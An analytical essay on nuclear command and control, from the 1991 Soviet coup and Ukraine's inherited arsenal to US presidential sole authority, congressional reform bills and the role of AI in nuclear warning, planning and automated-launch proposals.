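On 2 September, the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in Moscow whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. Gorbachev replied "Absolutely" and said there could be no question of their being out of central control. He also promised extra safeguards. The National Security Archive (2021), which published the Soviet record of the conversation, notes that Nunn was not reassured. Gorbachev's answer is defensible only if "central control" meant control by the General Staff. In Washington, the Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* urged Bush to quietly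 encourage Gorbachev to give the strategic forces to Yeltsin's elected Russian government.

At the Senate hearing, Blair accepted that Soviet safeguards were in many ways stricter than American ones, but he found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle had been the opposition of a few individual commanders. He thought a launch might have been possible if the plotters had persuaded the General Staff to give Yanaev a Cheget and had persuaded one or more of those commanders to cooperate.

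### Why the custodians gave way

The officers at Foros were supposed to obey only Gorbachev, but within a day they had left him and taken his terminal with them. Tsypkin blames soldiers' almost superstitious fear of the KGB, which over decades had accustomed them to accepting its interference without protest.

Fear was probably only part of the reason Kirillov complied. He had lost every line to Moscow, armed KGB guards surrounded him, and a full general had told him that the president knew what was happening. He asked questions, checked the equipment and kept trying to get through. He could not have restored the lines, and if he had refused to leave the next day, Gorbachev would still have had only a dead terminal.

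Denisov and Boldyrev had more freedom. They were in Moscow with working telephones, and Boldyrev, at least, knew by 8:00 on 19 August that the "rockslide" was part of a coup. Denisov got the KGB's permission to contact his own officers, but used it to remove the terminal instead of demanding that the KGB reconnect it. Vasil'ev objected to leaving the president without his crew, but gave way after Boldyrev passed on Denisov's assurance. None of the published testimony describes an officer of the General Staff insisting on the president's right to his place in the chain of command.

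The officers who would not give Yanaev a Cheget briefcase belonged to the same organisation that had taken Gorbachev's away. They seem to have been waiting to see who would win, and such caution protects a country from a usurper only while he looks weak. A sober, confident vice president with parliament's support might well have got a briefcase on 19 August.

Similar calculations affected the troops in Moscow. The plotters wanted them to use force against unarmed protesters, but military leaders refused because they had no faith in the coup and expected the army to take the blame for any bloodshed, according to The Moscow Times (2011). One man who had sent troops against civilians in earlier years told the newspaper that since 1988 his orders had come only by telephone, never in writing, and that Gorbachev had then acted as if he knew nothing about them. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's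 *The August Coup* records that elite KGB units also refused to fire on the crowd or disperse it. The coup collapsed because these forces would not fire, so the plotters never had to find out whether anyone would obey their orders on nuclear weapons.

The clearest weakness was that one man, Kryuchkov, controlled both the president's bodyguards and his telephones. In September 1991 Gorbachev's government took the bodyguards away from the KGB. In December Yeltsin, who was about to inherit the briefcase, put government communications under a separate agency. Sokov approves of this division because it meant no single official could both confine the president and cut off his communications.

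By Tsypkin's account, President Vladimir Putin abolished the communications agency in 2003 and moved its government telephone service into the Federal Protection Service, which also supplies his bodyguards. Tsypkin thinks this would make it difficult to cut off Putin's telephones, since the service answers only to the president. That is true of an attack by the secret police, but the move also gives the head of the Federal Protection Service control over both the president's telephones and his bodyguards, the two powers Kryuchkov used at Foros.

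Russia also kept the Soviet assignment of the three briefcases, so if a president disappears, nuclear control passes to the military. The prime minister is next in line for the presidency but has no briefcase. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian specialist on nuclear policy, proposed giving the prime minister the one held by the chief of the General Staff, but the government ignored the idea.

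## 1991 to 2025: Ukraine, Turkey and the American president's sole authority

On 25 December 1991, four months after the August coup, Gorbachev gave up his nuclear briefcase for good. About two hours before he resigned on television, he telephoned President Bush at Camp David. According to the White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the Soviet Union* (1991), he said he would transfer the authority to use nuclear weapons to the president of Russia, Boris Yeltsin, and that "there will be no disconnection."

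Yeltsin was due to collect the Cheget briefcase from Gorbachev's Kremlin office after the speech. He stayed away, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, defence minister since the coup, collected it instead. O'Clery (2016), a journalist who wrote a book about that day, blames Yeltsin's petulance and Gorbachev's pride for the last-minute change.

The transfer did not give Yeltsin sole authority. Time reported that his terminal worked only in conjunction with Shaposhnikov's, and that a third, held in reserve, could replace either. Budjeryn (2022) also writes in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* that the two men held launch authority jointly. But O'Clery writes that any one of the three briefcases was enough to authorise a launch, although only the president could lawfully order one. The joint version is more convincing because it is closer to what Gennady Pavlov, the Soviet nuclear specialist,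 had told American senators that September. According to the Los Angeles Times, he testified that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorise any launch that was not a retaliation.

### The consent of three other leaders

Much of the arsenal was now outside Russia. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons meant for the battlefield. Kazakhstan had 104 missiles with 1,040 warheads, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each.

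Before the Soviet Union dissolved, American officials believed that the leaders of these three republics and Russia had agreed to share control. One official described the arrangement to the Los Angeles Times (1991) as "collective," with each leader holding a veto. At a meeting in Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, on 21 December, the republics promised to keep the weapons under single control. But Kazakhstan seemed unwilling to let Yeltsin decide on the use of weapons on its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*.

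Eleven former republics agreed on the wording in Minsk on 30 December. DefenceTalk quotes the agreement as saying that the Russian president would decide on nuclear use "in agreement with the heads of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine," and after consulting the other members. Those three heads of state could therefore veto nuclear use, while the other seven only had to be consulted. The veto was temporary, because the agreement would stop applying to a state once the weapons had left its territory.

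The United States accepted this veto because it did not regard it as control of the weapons, so a state could hold the veto and still count as non-nuclear. This mattered because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to control nuclear weapons, and Washington wanted all three states to join on those terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty* states that Russia's duty to seek another state's agreement before using the weapons did not give that state "control" of them.

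The agreement had little practical force. In memoirs excerpted by the National Security Archive, the former secretary of state James Baker recalled that by March 1992 the quarrels between Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan were quickly making it irrelevant. The four heads of state could confer about a launch over a hotline, but the hotline was not connected to the equipment that authorised one.

### Kravchuk's spoken code

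President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine wanted a firmer guarantee, so he asked Ukrainian specialists to develop a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch from Ukrainian soil, but this was not feasible. Instead, he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, commander of the 43rd Rocket Army, which operated the missiles in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code.

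Budjeryn describes this arrangement in her book *Inheriting the Bomb*, and defended her account in a debate with Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *The Disintegration of the USSR*. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations of 1993 and 1994, remembered Ukrainian officials describing a stronger arrangement. They told him that the missiles needed an affirmative order from Kravchuk as well as one from Moscow, and they seemed sure that no missile would launch without it. Budjeryn replied that the affirmative order and the spoken code were apparently the same thing. If she is right, Kravchuk's veto was only procedural, because the launch equipment could work without his order.

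Budjeryn says that the veto relied entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. It probably also relied on Moscow sending the order through him. Bruce Blair believed that the General Staff could fire land-based missiles by remote command, and Perimeter could launch missiles without their crews. If either method worked for the silos in Ukraine, Moscow could have launched those missiles without Mikhtyuk, however loyal he was to Kravchuk. Ukraine never acquired a technical means of preventing such a launch.

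### What else Ukraine could do

Ukraine could not launch the missiles either. The briefcase and its authorisation code were in Moscow, and long underground cables carried orders from there directly to the missile units. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the "preplanned launch codes" stayed in the rocket army's command centres, but nobody denied that launch authority remained in Moscow. Officers in Ukraine whose allegiance was uncertain may therefore have held some of what a launch required.

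Some observers thought that Ukraine could break the locks. *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting*, a 1990s article in The Independent, argued that Ukraine must have engineers who could bypass the blocking mechanisms and retarget the missiles, since it had built most of them. Budjeryn partly agreed, telling Giacomo (2022) in the interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that Ukraine could technically have established control "with some effort." But the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them poorly suited to deterring neighbouring Russia. Ukraine also had no way to replace ageing warheads, and would have had to build much of a nuclear industry during an economic collapse.

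The point about range is weaker for the bombers, whose cruise missiles could fly about 2,500 kilometres and easily reach Moscow. But Ukraine's lack of a warhead industry affected every weapon in the country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the inheritance as "at most, a nuclear option."

Ukraine's strongest power was physical custody. Budjeryn's book says that Moscow kept control of three central warhead stores in Ukraine. Pifer objected that retired Russian officers had told him Ukrainians alone had custody of the warheads. Budjeryn conceded the point. She had since read a book by General Mykola Filatov, a former commander of one of the missile divisions, who writes that the stores joined Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. The Russian officers had trusted their Ukrainian counterparts, partly because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces.

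It is less clear when the custodians became loyal to Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told the Americans that almost all military personnel in the country had sworn allegiance to Ukraine in 1992, but Budjeryn dates the senior missile commanders' oath to February 1994. If she is right, Kravchuk's veto depended for two years on a general who had not sworn to obey him. Other units chose sides early. Mycio reports that in February 1992 a regiment of tanker pilots at the Uzin bomber base declared loyalty to Ukraine and refused an order to fly their aircraft to Russia.

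Custodians could also ignore Kravchuk. In early 1992 he suspended the transfer of tactical weapons from Ukraine to Russia. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar who took part in the debate on Budjeryn's book, dates the suspension to February, while Baker's memoirs date it to 12 March. Kravchuk had the law on his side, but the Ukrainian defence ministry, then under strong Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent. The last of these weapons had left by May.

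Moscow was in a hurry to get the tactical weapons back because they may have been easier to use. Budjeryn wrote that all of them had coded locks. But according to Sinovets, General Evgenii Maslin, who headed the 12th Main Directorate from 1992, said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with locks until 1993. Maslin was not responsible for the weapons in Ukraine, so his statement does not prove that they lacked locks. Russian officials may not have known whether the weapons had locks, which would have been reason enough to want them back.

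The long-range warheads gave Ukraine more bargaining power because the United States and Russia could not remove them or inspect the silos without its cooperation. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand them over in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996, before any crisis had tested the spoken code, and their removal ended the veto held by Kravchuk's successor.

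### Incirlik, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Incirlik, an airbase in southern Turkey that Turkish and American forces share, was then thought to hold about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs in vaults beneath its aircraft shelters. The United States neither confirms nor denies their presence.

The plotters used Turkish tankers from Incirlik to refuel fighters that rebel pilots were flying over Ankara. The government closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside electricity for about a week, so the Americans there had to use generators. Turkish police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, who had reportedly asked the Americans for asylum and been refused.

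Van did not command the Americans who guarded the bombs, and he is not known to have tried to reach the weapons. If he had tried, his men would have had to overcome the guards and open the vaults, and the coded locks would then have stopped them from arming the bombs. In those respects the plotters were in a weaker position than the generals in Algeria in 1961, who commanded some of the troops around the French device.

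Soviet officers at Foros and in Moscow also had to guess which side would soon control their country and their careers. The American guards at Incirlik had no such reason to wait for a winner, because they answered to a government that neither side in Turkey could replace. But a foreign garrison depends on its host for electricity and for safe passage in and out. The Turkish government could isolate the base within hours, and a hostile one could have used the bombs as leverage without detonating them.

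How long the locks would have held is uncertain. The journalist Eric Schlosser wrote in *The New Yorker* that week that a person with the right tools and training could open a vault and bypass the lock within a few hours. Bellovin had found no public evidence that anyone could bypass the newest type, but the safest assumption is that a lock provides time to recover or disable the bombs.

### The legal basis of sole authority

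Codes that kept plotters from using a bomb in Turkey would not restrain the American president, because his order releases them. No statute gives the president sole authority to order nuclear use. That authority rests on Article II of the Constitution, which makes him commander-in-chief, and on practice since Truman. In September 1948 Truman's National Security Council wrote that practice into a policy paper, NSC-30, which reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. Later presidents have kept this authority through their own directives.

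The Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war. In proposed legislation, Senator Markey's office (2025) cites the War Powers Resolution of 1973, under which presidents may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific authorisation from Congress, or in an emergency created by an attack. The office concludes that a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war would be unconstitutional.

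Presidents of both parties have read their powers more broadly. The Justice Department defended air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 by arguing that operations of limited scope and duration are not war in the constitutional sense. A nuclear first strike would be hard to call limited in that way, so Senator Edward Markey's argument is strong when no attack is under way or about to happen. But no court has ruled on it, and none could do so in the minute or two it takes the Pentagon's war room to send an order.

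### "Mr. President, that's illegal"

On 14 November 2017, during a confrontation with North Korea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the hearing at which Peter Feaver testified. It was the first hearing by either house's foreign affairs committee since 1976 on the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Senator Chris Murphy said openly that concern about President Trump's stability had prompted it.

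General Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told the senators that officers must refuse an illegal order. He said that if he doubted an order's legality, he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know.

Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, answered more definitely that the president could tell the defense secretary to order the reluctant commander to act and, if the commander still resisted, could replace either of them. Even so, McKeon and Kehler both advised against changing the system by law. McKeon thought it would be a mistake to change the presidency's powers because of distrust of one president, and Kehler feared that conflicting signals could cause confusion or paralysis in a crisis.

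Four days later, General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's former post, spoke at a security conference in Halifax, Canada. He said that if Trump gave him an illegal order, he would reply, "Mr. President, that's illegal." Hyten said Trump would then ask what would be legal, and he would offer other options. He added that an officer who carried out an unlawful order could go to prison for life.

Hyten was describing a negotiation that would probably end in some kind of strike, though newspapers reported his remarks as a promise to resist. He was also assuming that he would be on the call, although the war room could send the order without him. His test was whether the order was legal, and he did not claim a right to stop a strike that met the laws of war on necessity and proportionality, even if it would be a catastrophic mistake.

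### Milley's meeting of 8 January 2021

Two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then called in the senior officers responsible for the war room. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril*, he told them to follow the procedure whatever anyone said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood.

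Milley gave his own account under oath to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September 2021. He said he had told Pelosi that the president was the sole launch authority but did not launch alone, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He said he had held the meeting to refresh the officers' memory of the procedures, and had told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call. He testified that directives required the chairman to take part in the process so that the president was fully informed, and that he had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command.

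The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on what the officers were supposed to do if Trump had called and Milley could not be found. If the officers understood the meeting as a reminder to bring Milley onto the line, he had claimed no veto and had corrected a real weakness, since in exercises the advisers had often not been notified in time. If they understood that nothing could proceed without him, he had given himself the power to block a lawful order by not answering his phone. No published statement by the officers shows which they thought.

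Milley's case is much better documented than Schlesinger's reported instruction of 1974, because Milley described the meeting under oath within months. By law the chairman advises the president and commands no forces, so Milley could properly insist only on being heard.

### Proposals for a second signature

Several proposals would require other officials to consent to a launch order. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested that before any first use, the defense secretary should certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed requiring the consent of the vice president and the Speaker of the House instead.

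A requirement for a second signature is much stronger if the president cannot dismiss the second signatory. Suppose any official he asked would refuse half the time, independently of the others. If he could dismiss a defense secretary who refused and turn to the deputy, then to the next in line, he would obtain a signature by the third attempt with probability 1 − 0.5^3, or about 0.88. If he needed the vice president, whom he cannot dismiss, the probability would stay at 0.5. Each dismissal would take time and alert others, so a removable signatory would still be some check on the president, but a much weaker one than people might expect from a two-signature rule.

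Opponents object first that a second signature would be too slow. With missiles on the way, a president would have only minutes to decide, and the second person might be asleep or dead. Most proposals therefore apply only to first use, when the United States chooses the timing. This limit answers the objection but doesn't address the danger of a false alarm. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2017* (2017) would have barred first use without a declaration of war, but it exempted strikes ordered after the president had determined that the enemy had launched first. A president who believed a false warning, or claimed to believe it, could therefore still have launched alone.

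The deterrence argument for sole authority is that America's allies, such as South Korea and the members of NATO, rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons first against an overwhelming conventional attack. An enemy might be bolder if it thought a cabinet member or Congress could refuse. The argument is somewhat persuasive against requiring a vote in Congress, which could take days and would warn the enemy. It is much weaker against requiring a second official's signature, because no attacker could safely count on that official refusing.

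The constitutional objection depends on whose consent is required. Some lawyers argue that Congress cannot make the commander-in-chief's orders in war depend on a subordinate's consent. Others reply that if Congress alone can authorise a war, it can set conditions for starting one with nuclear weapons. Requiring the Speaker's consent would be the hardest to defend, because the Supreme Court has struck down laws that let part of Congress control how the executive carries out the law.

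In July 2025, on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test, a group of Nobel laureates meeting in Chicago called on all nuclear-armed states to adopt a "two-person rule" so that at least two people "are involved in any decision about the use of nuclear force." Their declaration, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, would cover retaliation as well as first use. The laureates also asked for longer decision times, which would make it more practical to involve a second person.

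However, the declaration leaves open the most important point, whether a second person could block a launch. A chairman of the Joint Chiefs who advises against a strike and is overruled has still been "involved" in the decision. The two-person rule for launch crews is stricter, since neither officer can fire without the other. Applying that rule to presidents and prime ministers would end sole authority, and the declaration does not say who the second person should be.

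### The bills in Congress

Since Barack Obama's presidency, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Ted Lieu of California have tried to require the consent of Congress. In a letter published by Markey's office, they later urged President Biden to change the policy himself before he left office. He did not, and a successor could have reversed such a directive.

Markey and Lieu announced a new version of their bill two days after Trump returned to office. In *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), they pointed out that the president does not even have to inform the defense secretary before ordering a launch. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) had seven sponsors and went to the Foreign Relations Committee. BillTrack50 (2025) still listed it in committee in March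 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

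## 2018 to 2026: AI in nuclear command and the promises of human control

Congress has left the president free to order a nuclear strike alone, but it has been more willing to restrict machines. The United States is modernising its nuclear command system while its armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence analysis, targeting, logistics and budgeting. Nuclear operations are one of the slower areas of AI adoption. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work.

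### From the sensor to the silo

American warning systems detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile.

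Agahi also describes two uses that are still proposals. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. The second use might have helped in June 1980, when a bad computer chip produced false alerts.

Assessment is harder to automate, because officers have to decide whether a launch is an attack. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi objects that AI may be good at spotting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a real threat. Stanislav Petrov relied on that kind of context when he dismissed the false alarm of 1983.

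The Soviet Union had already tried to automate part of this judgement with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. They write that the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A modern system would handle far more data, but officials would still choose much of what went into it.

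The Pentagon used AI for planning during the 2026 war with Iran, but only for conventional operations. Its use in drafting nuclear strikes is conjecture, though plausible. Congress has endorsed AI for making planning more efficient, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was worried enough about its use in nuclear targeting to introduce a bill in June 2026 that would ban it. A president who wants a strike outside the prepared options must now wait hours or days for planners and lawyers. If software could draft a new option in minutes, the president would wait less, and the planners and lawyers would have less opportunity to object.

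The best-documented use of AI in relaying orders is to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, and Scharre and Depp mention work on this. There is no public sign that anyone intends to replace the officers in the Pentagon's war room with AI. The technical obstacles would be small, since ordinary software can check a president's code and send an encrypted message, but the officers are there partly to ask questions that checking a code doesn't settle.

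Firing is the step in nuclear command that needs AI least, since Perimeter and the American airborne command posts could already bypass the missile crews. Those systems automate the execution of a human decision. An automated decision to launch is still hypothetical, as far as public evidence shows. Schwartz and Horowitz, who take the danger more seriously than many, describe it as something a country like Russia *could* do.

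Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. Much less is public about what the other eight nuclear states are doing.

### Trusting the machine too much

A person between the computer and the weapon can catch the computer's mistakes only if that person is prepared to disbelieve it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop questioning its conclusions. An officer with this bias still has a veto but is less likely to see a reason to use it.

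Better equipment can make the bias worse, because people who rarely see a system fail have little reason to doubt it. Petrov was suspicious of the Soviet satellites partly because they were new. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years, and the officers on duty catch 99 percent of them. On average, one false alarm gets past the officers every 1,000 years. If AI cuts the false alarms to one every hundred years, most officers will never see one. If they then catch only 80 percent of them, one will get past every 500 years, twice as often as before.

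If a system produces *f* false alarms a year and officers catch a share *h* of them, *f*(1 − *h*) get through. In this example, the new software reduces the risk only if the officers still catch more than 90 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why testing the software alone cannot establish that a warning system has become safer. The test would also have to measure what share of unexpected false alarms the officers catch.

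An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how the bias can work outside nuclear command. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

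Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with a chatbot. The analyst had asked about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

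One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war." The second claim is the source's opinion, and boarding a Chinese ship might not have led to war. CNN relied on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions. But four people familiar with the episode confirmed the plan to intercept the ship, according to a reprint of the article on the website nuclear-news (2026).

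Only the analyst's mistake was clearly automation bias. The officers who acted on the report apparently thought they were trusting a colleague, because its familiar format hid how the analyst had reached the conclusion. They needed to know that a computer was involved, and a warning to distrust computers would not have told them that.

The bias may also be stronger in some custodians than in others. Several of CNN's sources said young analysts were more likely to trust these tools uncritically. Officials also described AI systems operating under different orders and safety standards, with no common rules for checking their output. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

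In the case of the ship, the officials could check the report because the operation took time to prepare. A president who believes missiles are on the way may have six minutes or less to decide. His advisers may all be looking at the same computer-generated assessment, in which case the people in the chain would be repeating one judgement rather than judging independently.

### The case for an American Dead Hand

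Some strategists see the shortage of time as a reason to rely less on people. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz quote their description of it as "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence."

Their argument starts with new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones, which leave less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy the American command system before the president could order retaliation. That hope would weaken deterrence, even if most American weapons survived. An automated system would remove that hope, because killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation.

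The first part of the argument is reasonable. American presidents already have very little time to decide, and weapons that shorten it further make an attack on the leadership more tempting. But the conclusion does not follow, because there are other ways to retaliate after the president's death. Eisenhower gave some commanders permission in advance, and Soviet engineers facing the same problem very probably left the last decision to duty officers in a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin would need to show that a machine deserves more trust than those officers.

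Critics have raised several objections to giving the decision to a machine:

- Nobody has the data to train it. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so a machine-learning system would have to learn from simulations and guesses. This objection is strong against AI but weaker against a simple system with fixed rules, such as one that reacts to several nuclear explosions and a loss of communications.
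- Automated systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Software in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner was responsible for fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, although engineers had far more experience of flying than anyone has of nuclear war.
- Computers may act too fast for anyone to correct them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off share prices within minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not.
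- An enemy could hack the system, either to disable it or to start a war. Disconnecting it from the internet would not be enough, because American and Israeli hackers reached Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, which was also disconnected.

Hacking also threatens command systems run by people. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command. Many did so in a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A machine with launch authority would increase the danger, because a hacker would have to deceive only the machine.

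Even people who favour more AI in nuclear command have mostly rejected letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, but that accountable humans should always make the moral judgement to use the weapons. Their argument does not refute Lowther and McGiffin's claim about deterrence, because an enemy may well fear an unaccountable machine more than an accountable officer.

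A better answer to their claim is to make nuclear forces and communications harder to destroy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend this because states that fear losing their leaders and their ability to retaliate have the strongest defensive reason to automate. It would be expensive, but it would reduce an enemy's hope of winning with a first strike, and it would not add a computer that could start a war by mistake.

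### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's nuclear command. The threat is meant to deter foreign governments from trying to kill Kim Jong Un, who dominates the state and faces enemies with much stronger conventional forces.

"Automatic" in North Korea's law could refer to a standing order to officers, who might still disobey it, rather than a decision by a machine. A truly automated decision would require sensors to detect the attack and equipment to fire the missiles. The law is good evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to believe, but much weaker evidence that it has built such a system.

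The difference between relying on officers and relying on a machine may matter less for deterrence than it seems. An enemy planning to kill Kim would be reckless to count on the officers refusing or the machine failing.

### Are automated threats more frightening?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to protect a country from attack, but a government might also use it to support aggression. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, because an opponent cannot frighten a computer into backing down.

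Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops, but did not explicitly threaten a nuclear attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

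Respondents then read one of two versions of an explicit threat. In both, Putin promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed his order. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its sensors detected the attack.

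Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It also made respondents more reluctant to defy Putin. In the automated version, 20 percent strongly opposed defying him, compared with 10.9 percent in the other version.

The second experiment, in February 2024, tested milder wording on about 1,060 adults. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include a way to override it. In October 2024 they gave the milder wording to 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions in random order. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat in each experiment.

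| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Reluctance to defy the threat | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 adults | Up | No significant change | Up |
| 117 members of Parliament | No significant change | Up about 9 points | No significant change |

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent." The theory predicts that people will back down because they find an automated threat more believable. Respondents in the larger public sample did find it more believable, but they were not significantly more willing to back down. The politicians were more willing to back down, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about the same level with Putin in charge (38.5 percent) as with a computer in charge (39.1 percent).

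Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive a retreat in the face of an unprecedented threat. Both are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

A third possibility is that the result is due to chance. The 9-point change represents only ten or eleven of the 117 politicians. They answered three main questions, and even if automation affected none of the answers, three independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^3). The result for backing down meets that threshold (p ≈ 0.04 on the full seven-point scale and 0.01 in a simpler version), but it needs repeating.

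Making a threat explicit raised the perceived chance of nuclear use more consistently than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of respondents who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. Among the politicians, an explicit threat with Putin in charge raised the perceived chance by almost 4 points, and automation added less than 1 point. A leader could therefore get much of the benefit by threatening clearly and still making the decision himself.

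A real government would also have to persuade its enemies that the machine existed. A trustworthy source told the respondents that it was switched on, but a real adversary could not inspect the software and would suspect a bluff. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz add that a claim to have handed nuclear weapons to a computer may be more credible from an autocratic regime known to distrust its own military.

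### What governments have promised

Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, Britain, France and China as having made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Their list does not include Russia, which has Perimeter. A government can abandon a policy commitment whenever it wants, and outsiders would find it extremely hard to check whether it had broken one.

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping reached the best-known agreement in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Accounts of it differ in a way that matters for the people who carry out orders. Scharre and Depp write that China publicly agreed that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an informal agreement not to automate nuclear decision-making. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) goes further and equates the agreement with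 a rule requiring human action when the military executes a president's decision.

Nextgov's version probably overstates the agreement. An agreement about decisions would leave each president free to automate every step after his decision. The agreement is also not legally binding, so Schwartz and Horowitz want a treaty that includes more nuclear states and requires each to write the promise into its own law.

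The rule that Nextgov had in mind is section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress made it national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The text, available online as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, lists three things that AI should not undermine: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

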